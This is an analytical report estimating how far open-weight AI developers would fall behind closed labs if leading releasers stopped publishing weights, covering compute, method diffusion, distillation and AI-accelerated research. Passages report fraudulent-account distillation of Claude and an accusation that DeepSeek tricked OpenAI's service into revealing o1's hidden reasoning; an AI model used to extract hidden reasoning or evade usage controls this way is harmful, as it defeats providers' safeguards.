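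Amazon designed Ergo to be cheap and fast. Amazon reports that on its held-out programming test, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Faisal reports that Ergo can generate more than 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 chips, and 2,200 with an additional Amazon chip.

Ergo's speed could help Amazon's research as well as its customers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each task, so a faster model allows more experiments on the same chips. Ergo's cost advantage over Kimi K3.1 Pro is small, though, and may partly reflect the prices of the two services. Other developers may gain less from Ergo's design. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, which may make it harder to run elsewhere at first.

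Amazon's total computing capacity is a poor guide to how much its own models receive. OpenAI will use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium capacity under a deal Amazon announced, about seven times the power of the Horinger buildings. Counting those two gigawatts as compute for open models would credit Ergo's developers with chips that a closed competitor will use.

The deal shows that Amazon has enough capacity to give its open-weight team more compute than Moonshot or Z.ai is likely to have. Its business incentives to do so are mixed. Its investment in OpenAI gives it a reason to want OpenAI's closed models to succeed, but its cloud business also earns money when customers run open models on its chips.

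### The other likely successors

Nvidia makes the chips that most of its competitors have to buy, so chip supply is unlikely to hold back its models. But each chip it uses for research is one it can't sell. The weak results of Nemotron 3 Ultra suggest that access to chips isn't enough to produce strong models, or that Nvidia had not yet used a large share of its chips to train them.

Meta has the infrastructure to train models close to the best closed ones, as Muse Spark showed. But it keeps its best model, Muse Wonder, closed, so its research compute helps its open models only after a delay, and only if Meta decides to publish. A general stop to weight releases would probably include Meta.

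Reliable figures for the compute of Mistral, Thinking Machines and Reflection are hard to find, but their models give some indirect evidence. Mistral Large 4 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both did much better than Meta's Muse Spark Open on Amazon's programming test, so a start-up can evidently train a better open model than a much richer company chooses to publish.

All three companies could probably afford a training run of 10^25 operations, given its estimated cost of $14 million. Experiments would strain their budgets more. If they spend about as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai did, a closed leader outspends them by 10 to 20 times or more. Reflection is the least certain of the three because it had not released a model by July 2026, so it isn't yet clear how well it uses its compute.

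### Compute ratios for each scenario

The ranges below combine these figures using calculation and judgement, because nobody has published the research compute of most of the companies involved. Each ratio compares a successor with one leading closed developer.

| Scenario | Likely successors | Ratio for one training run | Ratio for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow stop | Moonshot, Z.ai | 7 to 30 | 10 to 40 |
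| Chinese stop | Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Thinking Machines, Mistral | 3 to 30 | 3 to 20 |
| General stop | Small companies, non-profits, universities | 10 to 100 | 20 to several hundred |

For a narrow stop, the training ratio of 7 compares GPT-5 with a run of about 10^25 operations, and the ratio of 30 uses Nesov's hypothetical figure for Fable 5. The research range starts from Anthropic's spending, which is more than ten times that of either MiniMax or Z.ai. The upper end allows for OpenAI's bigger budget and further American chip restrictions. Moonshot could fall outside this range, because its budget isn't public.

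The training ratio for a Chinese stop would probably start near 10, given the estimate for Ergo. It could fall to about three if Amazon or Meta put 3×10^25 operations into an open model while closed developers stayed near 10^26. The research ratio also depends on how much rich companies commit to open models. It would be three if one of them treated its open models as a main product, and 20 if it treated them as a side project or if the rich companies lost interest and a start-up took the lead. Most of this range is more favourable than the one for a narrow stop, even though more developers would have stopped.

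In a general stop, only developers some way behind the frontier would remain. A developer that could spend $14 million on a final run would have a training ratio of about 10. A university group with $1.4 million could afford 10^24 operations, for a ratio of 100. The research ratio would be at least 20 for a company with the average budget of MiniMax and Z.ai, and over 200 for a non-profit with a tenth of that budget. Several such groups could pool their chips for one large run, but none of them has the compute for the experiments needed beforehand.

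## How methods and capabilities reach the remaining developers

A developer that can't afford many experiments can still learn from other developers' experiments. In the best-documented cases, a capable team needed four to seven months to get a closed developer's new method working. If the leading open developers withheld their weights but kept publishing papers, this delay would probably grow by two months at most. If they also stopped publishing papers, it could reach six to twelve months, though not immediately, because their old papers would stay useful for a year or more.

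### Inventing, copying and borrowing

In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho considers how a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute could keep up. It could invent better methods than they do, copy theirs, or train on the outputs of their models. Each approach helps it catch up only if it gains more than its rivals do. For example, a new method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged.

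Poorer developers also invent useful methods. DeepSeek invented GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and MLA, a more efficient design for part of a language model. A shortage of chips may also push a developer to try risky ideas that would save a lot of compute. But richer companies can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, and thinks rich companies are likely to invent faster than poor ones.

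Copying works in both directions. Closed developers can read DeepSeek's papers and examine its models, and researchers also move from small laboratories to large ones. Ho therefore doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap. If the releases stopped, closed developers would lose a source of ideas too, but they would probably lose less than the successors, since they run more experiments of their own.

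Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, clearly favours poorer developers. Ho tentatively guesses that it lets a developer reach similar abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

### Reconstructing a method from hints

AlphaFold 2 is a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Ho writes that a small team of academics nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, with little public information about how it worked.

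Reasoning models spread faster. DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview, and several other companies had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4×10^24 operations to train, and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. Ho compares the rapid spread to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, the others put much more effort into it.

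Some of DeepSeek's speed in building R1 may have come from distillation rather than reconstruction, though. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its service into revealing o1's hidden reasoning. Getting a method to work is also only part of catching up. By Cloutier and colleagues' measure, DeepSeek needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview's scores.

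Both cases probably make copying look easier than it usually is. They involved famous breakthroughs that many groups wanted to reproduce, and teams that tried and failed would have attracted less notice. A developer that knows a method still has to train a new model with it. Ho allows three months for that, during which the closed developers move further ahead.

Many improvements come without any such demonstration. Gated Delta Networks, which reduce the computation needed to process long texts, were published in late 2024. About a year and a half later, by the middle of 2026, related designs were in frontier-scale models, including Kimi K3, according to Interconnects. The method was public throughout, but no closed product had shown that it would work at full scale, so developers had to find out for themselves.

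Moonshot estimates that Kimi K3 uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, thanks to its new design and better training and data. A developer taking Moonshot's place that knew of none of these changes, and found no substitutes, would need roughly 2.5 times as much compute for the same result.

### Papers, weights and people

The leading open developers supply much of the research that others read. In early 2026 the most popular papers on Hugging Face came largely from ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba's Qwen team, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Popular papers aren't necessarily useful for training a frontier model, but American developers do use this research. Thinking Machines says the mixture-of-experts design of its Inkling model largely follows DeepSeek V3, which was 19 months old when Inkling came out.

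Anyone who runs a model needs its exact design, so publishing weights reveals the design even without a paper. Weights reveal much less about how the developer chose its training data, set up its reinforcement learning or ruled out ideas that failed. A good technical report can explain all of that. But if the leaders published reports without weights, other developers couldn't test the models to see whether the methods worked as well as described.

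The reason developers stop releasing weights may affect whether they also stop publishing papers. A company that withholds weights to sell more of its own service could still publish to attract staff and attention. A government that wanted to keep technology in the country would have more reason to restrict technical reports as well.

Informal exchange would be harder to stop. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that Chinese laboratories deliberately build on each other's published work, while employees in Silicon Valley tell friends their models' latest technical secrets after work. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, their likely successors would include Amazon, Meta and Thinking Machines, which recruit from the same pool of people as OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees at these companies would still hear such secrets, and the companies could still hire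 people who had used a method elsewhere. A university group in another country would learn much less this way and might depend almost entirely on papers.

### What distillation can transfer

To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, filters the responses and trains its own model to predict the good ones. The most useful responses include the model's reasoning as well as the final answer. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, puts a typical data set at around a million prompts. Training on these responses, called supervised fine-tuning, gives the new model a basic ability to attempt a kind of task. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the new model has to make its own attempts, though another model can grade them.

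DeepSeek trained several smaller Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. The results, in per cent, come from Ho's essay. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA Diamond tests science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
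| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA. Ho calculates that distillation saved several times the pre-training compute on GPQA and more than a hundred times on MATH. The saving depends so much on the test that neither figure is a good estimate of the overall saving.

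Ho also gives a broader measure based on Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It beat other open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on one-sixth as many tokens. The institute made other improvements besides distillation, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models also suggest that distillation is efficient. They are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. However, the mini models do noticeably worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

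Experiments show that the benefit depends on what the student can already do. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from under 1% to 52–55%. Training on questions and answers without the reasoning raised it only to 3%. On the harder MATH benchmark, answers alone raised the score from 1% to 11%, and adding the reasoning raised it to 12–16%. A starting score below 1% on school arithmetic suggests that the original model often failed to answer in the required format, so some of the improvement may have come from learning that format.

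*DistillGuard* (2026) started with a better student, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters that already scored 68.4% on a 500-question version of MATH. After distillation from the larger Qwen3-14B, it scored 67.8%. Its programming score fell by three points, and its conversation score rose slightly. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the training data, the MATH score fell to 31.4%, so careless distillation can make a student much worse.

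All these students are tiny compared with Ergo or Kimi K3, and the size of the gains wouldn't carry over to models that large. But a developer would probably still get the most from a teacher on tasks its own model is weak at, and little on tasks the model already does well.

### How much Chinese developers owe to distillation

If Moonshot and Z.ai rely on distilling closed American models, the lag after a narrow stop would depend on how well American companies protect their services.

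In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Lambert estimated in Interconnects that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. For comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, argues that distillation is vital to Chinese progress. It notes that even a third of those tokens would exceed the data set DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion, by "orders of magnitude". By Lambert's estimate, a third would be about 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The three companies' shares were also very unequal:

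| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |

DeepSeek's share would have been smaller than R1's fine-tuning set, and Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on V4. MiniMax took by far the most but did not have the best open model on any of the dates compared so far. These figures cover only the use that Anthropic detected, and the companies may have distilled other American models too.

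CNAS also argues that the companies would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if distillation weren't worthwhile. It probably is worthwhile, but that doesn't make it essential. Lambert describes it as a shortcut to more compute for companies that can't buy enough chips, since they can pay for a closed service as they use it. Distillation could then be worth the money even if it shortened the lag by only a few weeks.

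Nobody outside these companies can measure the effect directly. CNAS explains that researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. They would also need data that the companies keep secret.

Lambert's own estimate of distillation's contribution has fallen. In February, Lambert thought distillation probably explained a large portion of open models' ability to keep catching up, though less as reinforcement learning grew. After Kimi K3 came out in July, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that distillation from closed American models had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". One reason is that Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, probably too late for Moonshot to use it as a teacher for K3.

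That argument rules out Fable 5 but not older models. Raschka's release lag of 95 days means closed models first reached K3's level on 23 April, the day GPT-5.5 came out. Moonshot could have used GPT-5.5 or its predecessors for some of K3's training. Lambert's other, stronger reason is that turning the first fine-tuned version into a model as good as K3 takes much more work, including reinforcement learning that Moonshot has to do itself.

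In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) draws on experience at Zyphra, a developer that distils other companies' models, and similarly thinks that losing access to American models would not greatly slow Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, although less efficiently. A developer can also have its own model try each problem many times and train it on the correct solutions, or pay human experts to write solutions, as American companies do. Zyphra prefers distillation because it is cheaper and less trouble.

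China's expert-data industry is small, which CNAS takes as a sign that developers there depend on distillation. Beren thinks the industry could grow quickly if developers needed it. Both could be right, since a company can rely on a cheap source of training data today and still be able to replace it. Replacing it would cost money and probably take some months, but the evidence doesn't suggest that progress would stop.

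### Leaders' weights as teachers and bases

OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit competitors from training on their models' outputs, but the terms of many Chinese open models allow it. Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that this gives Western companies a legal, indirect route to abilities that may have come from American closed models. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, that route would no longer extend to new models.

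Thinking Machines trained Inkling's base model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then began post-training by fine-tuning it on data from open models, including Kimi K2.5. This first step used a small fraction of the post-training compute. Most went to reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Without data from Chinese models, Thinking Machines would have needed another way to start post-training, but most of the work would have been the same.

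*TraceForge* (2026) shows that an old open model can still help train other models. The project used Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model whose terms allowed distillation, to train a generator that writes reasoning in a style familiar to the student model. Students trained on this reasoning scored 21 points higher in one comparison, and 35 in another, than students trained on Qwen3.8-Max's own reasoning and answers. How a developer prepares the data can therefore matter as much as the teacher's strength. Lambert similarly reports that the teams behind fully open reasoning data have struggled to use the strongest teachers and often get better results from smaller ones.

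That makes the loss of new teacher models less serious at first. It would matter more once closed models could do something that no open-weight model could. Lambert's example of where distillation helps most is a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A successor would have to develop such a skill from scratch, pay experts for examples, or use a closed model of its own. Amazon and Meta have closed models, so they could still distil legally after Chinese developers stopped releasing weights to the public, but a start-up or university probably couldn't.

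Open weights can also serve as a base for further training. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, about a quarter of the total compute came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Training an equivalent base itself would have required Cursor to use about a third more compute than it did. Based on Epoch's estimate of K2.5's training compute and the rental price assumed earlier for training runs, that would have cost about $8 million. Cursor probably benefited more from not needing the time and experience it takes to train a good base.

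### How many models depend on Chinese weights

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and the derivatives other people built on them. It used Hugging Face tags to identify each derivative's parent model, and excluded repackaged copies and models with five downloads or fewer. The share of new derivatives built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. In February 2026, Qwen alone accounted for 69% of new derivatives, while the share built on Meta's Llama had fallen from a peak of 44% to 11%.

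If both figures are right, DeepSeek, Moonshot and all other Chinese developers except Alibaba together accounted for only about 1%. A narrow stop would therefore disrupt people who adapt models much more than it would lengthen the lag. Moonshot would still have the best open model, but most developers who start from new Qwen models would need another supplier. February may overstate Qwen's usual share because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand put its share at 40% or more over the ten months from May 2025.

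Later counts of Qwen derivatives are also large, but they vary with who is counting and how. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 report in which Hugging Face counted 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day that year. Alibaba's own figure was more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026).

These numbers are weak evidence about the developers who might release the most capable open models if the current leaders stopped. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data, and Qwen's lead comes mainly from its small models. Someone who adapts a small Qwen model to sort customer emails depends on Alibaba but isn't a candidate to replace it as a leading developer. Thinking Machines, which could become a leading open developer, trained its own base model.

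If the leading developers stopped releasing weights, the existing base models would age. In the spring of 2026, the investor Tunguz calculated that leading American open models were eight months old on average and Chinese ones seven weeks. Cursor chose a base model that was eight weeks old. If Chinese developers had stopped then, their models would have reached the American models' eight-month average a little over six months later. Companies that wanted a recent base model would have had to wait for one of the successors.

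### If closed developers reveal less

Closed developers already hide some of what rivals could learn from. Google's Gemini used to display its full reasoning, and Lambert thinks Google probably stopped because it feared distillation. Hiding the reasoning only partly prevents distillation. *The Distillation Game* found that student models still learned a fair amount from summaries of the reasoning, and TraceForge suggests that a developer can write its own reasoning for another model's answers.

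A company or a government can also limit who uses a model. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration had put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models shortly before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. Such limits would matter most in a narrow stop, because Moonshot and Z.ai would have fewer strong models to learn from. They would affect the American successors less in a Chinese stop, because those developers could still try the restricted models and the terms of service already bar them from training on the outputs.

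Enforcement is difficult. CNAS describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts simultaneously, and reports that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Developers also can't monitor everyone who uses their models. Amazon, for example, promises its cloud customers not to share their prompts with the companies whose models it hosts. Lambert considers a complete block almost impossible and doubts that any leading company will soon withdraw its API to achieve one.

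Closed developers could also keep their best models entirely private. Rivals would then get their first hints about those models later, although private models do not count toward the lag.

### A range for the delay

| How the method or ability spread | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Closed product, with few details published | AlphaFold 2 to the academic version | 7 months |
| Closed product, with few details published | o1-preview to DeepSeek R1 | 4.3 months |
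| Published research, with no proof at full scale | Gated Delta Networks to frontier models | about 18 months |
| Open weights as a teacher | Kimi K2.5 to Inkling | about 6 months |
| Open weights as a base | Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 | about 2 months |

The current range of four to seven months comes from AlphaFold 2 and R1. Both intervals start at the closed product's release, so they leave out any time the developer had already been using the method privately.

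If the leaders withheld only their weights, successors could still read about new methods. They could no longer build on a new base model, which takes two months, but the strongest successors already train their own. They would also lose access to new models to use as teachers, which might delay them by up to two months while they found other ways to produce their first training data. The estimated total delay is four to nine months, with the lower end applying to a company such as Amazon or Meta that has a strong closed model of its own.

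Without the leaders' papers, a successor would have to reconstruct closed developers' methods itself. A very good team could reconstruct a famous method in four to seven months, as DeepSeek and the academics did. Finding the many smaller improvements that closed developers don't disclose, and that open developers now publish, would take longer. If half of a successor's progress came from methods that took seven months to arrive and half from methods that took 18, the average delay would be a little over 12 months, though that split is an assumption. Six to twelve months seems reasonable for a well-funded successor, and a small company or university could easily take longer.

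In a narrow stop, the delay would hardly change, because Moonshot and Z.ai would still publish both weights and papers. In a Chinese stop, it would depend mostly on whether the Chinese developers kept publishing papers. In a general stop, the delay would probably be at the top of the range or beyond it, because the remaining developers would lack both the leaders' new work and the compute to repeat many of the experiments.

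None of these increases would be immediate. Thinking Machines was still using a DeepSeek design after 19 months, and Gated Delta Networks took about as long to reach frontier models, so successors would have a large stock of published ideas to work through. The delay would stay close to today's four to seven months at first, then rise over the following year or so as closed developers moved on to methods nobody had described publicly.

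## How fast the closed frontier is moving

On Epoch AI's index, the closed frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. Some closed laboratories have probably sped up since then. METR estimates that in the year to October 2026, Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast as before. A faster frontier doesn't necessarily lengthen the lag, because the open-weight developers that take over may benefit from the same methods and tools. The lag grows if the closed developers keep whatever sped them up to themselves.

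### Growth in compute and efficiency

A developer can improve a model by training it with more compute or by using that compute more efficiently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls the product of training compute and efficiency "effective compute". If a company triples its training compute and doubles its efficiency, its effective compute grows sixfold.

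Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast efficiency grows. They related each model's capability score C to its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. Comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama gives an estimate of k. Meta trained each generation in the same way, so b was constant within it and the differences in score must come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Using that average, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. Since exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute developers needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of about six each year.

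The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. Using Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives a factor of 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. They got a factor of 9 when they tracked the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest scores.

One unit on their scale is about 24 points on Epoch's, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the former and 20 points apart (130 and 150) on the latter. With the same methods, ten times as much training compute therefore adds about 9 points, or 7 to 11 depending on the Llama generation.

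Growth in training compute is harder to estimate for 2026, because Epoch AI's figure of 4.8 times a year outside China is almost two years old. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 operations in March 2023. Based on its speculative figure for Grok 4, training compute grew 3.9 times a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, released in July 2025. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, it grew only 1.6 times a year. Anthropic's small 2026 training runs fit the slower rate better.

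If compute has grown slowly, efficiency must have grown more than sixfold a year. Under the formula above, a gain of 14 points a year implies that effective compute grows about 33-fold a year. The table shows the efficiency growth that results from dividing this figure by each of the two growth rates for compute.

| Quantity | Growth a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier on the ECI | 14 points | Epoch AI, since September 2024 |
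| Training compute of leading models | 1.6 to 3.9 times | Calculated from Epoch's estimates, 2023 to 2025 |
| Efficiency | 6 times (1 to 50) | Ho and colleagues |
| Efficiency | 8 to 20 times | Calculated from the first two rows |

The last row is a rough estimate because k comes from models that predate large-scale reinforcement learning. Some of the efficiency in that row is actually compute that developers used for reinforcement learning or for longer reasoning.

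### The speed-up of 2024

The pace of 14 points a year follows an earlier speed-up. Epoch AI estimates a pace of only 6 points a year for models without reasoning. When Ho and colleagues had a program choose the date of the change, it chose the spring of 2024 and estimated that the rate of progress had almost doubled. But on simulated data with no acceleration, their method still reported one 38% of the time on average.

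Other measures mostly agree. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR earlier estimated that the length of task a model can complete doubled every seven months, but found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2025, or roughly tenfold growth a year. But one of the four measures Epoch AI checked for acceleration, an index based on the WeirdML V2 programming test, showed none. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on.

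Much of the 2024 speed-up came from one family of methods. Open developers adopted these methods within months, and their lag behind the closed frontier was near its lowest when DeepSeek released R1.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The most dramatic evidence of a newer acceleration comes from OpenAI. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in huge amounts of text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published this loss for OpenAI's models, calling it log-perplexity, and proposed that companies use it to compare their progress.

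GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a 37% probability, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss record of 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR's range for the speed-up is 4 to 10 times and that METR found no matching acceleration in the ECI.

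One reason for the mismatch is that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's models improved a great deal while their loss barely moved, so a sudden drop in loss doesn't show that progress has suddenly sped up. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has also suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

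OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code, so a model trained on more code would do better on it without improving as much on other text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the loss by itself. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

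The drop may also have come from OpenAI working through a backlog of research, which can speed up progress only once. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems in early 2026 and applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about that time in similar terms.

Anthropic's record, which Kaplan published in December, supports this reading. 机器之心 lists the values. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, a rate of 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, a rate of 0.043 a year. Anthropic uses different text from OpenAI, so their losses aren't comparable, but their changes of pace are. Anthropic's pretraining sped up about twofold, with no two-year stall to recover from. A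 twofold speedup is therefore a much safer basis for estimating the lag than a sevenfold one.

### When methods matter more than chips

Kaplan has said that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains, but this may not help developers with fewer chips much, because closed developers have more compute for finding better methods and publish few of them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how closely closed developers guard their methods. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers.

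The faster efficiency grows, the more extra compute a developer with older methods needs to keep up. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a successor whose methods are six months old needs 2.4 times as much compute as a closed developer to train an equally good model. If it grows twentyfold, the successor needs 4.5 times as much. A rich company such as Amazon might make up that difference with its own chips. A successor whose methods were a year old would need 6 to 20 times as much compute, which few companies could or would pay for.

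Successors may also gain less from a method they know about if it works best in large training runs. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an invented example in which a design saves about a tenth of the compute in a tiny run and three-quarters in a run of 10^25 operations. The strongest successors already train at about that size, so they would lose little, but a university group with a tenth of that compute might lose more.

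A developer that can't pretrain a better base model can still make progress for a while. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open reasoning models whose base models were equally good at predicting text. Their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the open frontier's, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. So roughly half of recent progress in open models seems to come from later training and longer reasoning. A successor limited to today's base models might advance at about half the usual pace, though the developers in Ivanov's data could learn from a steady supply of new open models.

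### AI research by AI models

Closed developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. If their best models stay private, the developers who take over open-weight work can't get the same help.

METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic for its assessment, found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

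Doubling overall progress takes more than doubling research. In the figures from Ho and colleagues, better methods supply 0.30 of the frontier's 0.55 units of progress a year, and more compute supplies the rest. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve 2.8 times as fast to double the total. Cotra gets a similar figure, 2 to 3 times, and assumes that research labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that research output grows with the square root of each. Labour then has to increase 4 to 9 times, the square of that figure, and perhaps 10 times once researchers have used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

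That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more objective measure, reporting that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But more code doesn't mean proportionally more research, and nobody may have bothered to write some of it before.

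Outsiders have proposed other explanations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that the data also fit a one-off jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

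The cause of Anthropic's speed-up matters a great deal for successors. Open developers already use reinforcement learning, so they can share the speed-up if that caused it, but they mostly can't if unreleased models did. METR's researchers saw unpublished evidence, which is a reason to take their attribution seriously, but outsiders can't check it.

The lead of unreleased models is easier to measure. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's version of the ECI, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. At the 29 points a year that dprkay reads from METR's trend line, that is a lead of about three months. (The 29 points can't be compared with Epoch's 14, because scores on Anthropic's version are more spread out. From o3 to Fable 5, it shows a rise of 21 points where Epoch's shows 15.)

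Successors can therefore still get help from public models that are only a few months behind in capability. Their bigger disadvantage may be that they can run fewer copies. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from the doubling that a shortage of compute for experiments has not yet slowed Anthropic, but thinks it still could. If it did, the closed developers would slow down, and a successor with fewer chips would probably hit the same limit sooner.

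### Shared and unshared speed-ups

Whether a faster frontier lengthens the lag depends on what keeps the successor behind. If the successor copies everything the closed developers do with a six-month delay, and the frontier rises by 14 points a year, the successor is 7 points behind. If both move twice as fast, the gap grows to 14 points, but the lag is still six months.

Another successor might know all the same methods but have a tenth of the training compute. By the conversion above, it would be about 9 points behind however fast the frontier moves. If everyone's progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, its lag would fall from about eight months to four. Real successors are behind in both methods and compute, so if everyone sped up equally, their score gap would probably widen while their lag in months shrank a little.

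If the successor does not share the speed-up and advances at a fraction r of the closed frontier's pace, the lag instead grows by 12 × (1 − r) months a year. The next table applies this formula to METR's central estimate and to the ends of its interval.

| Closed developers' speed-up | Successor gets none of it | Successor gets half | Successor gets all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.8 months a year | 1.4 months a year | 0 |
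| 2 times | 6 months a year | 3 months a year | 0 |
| 3 times | 8 months a year | 4 months a year | 0 |

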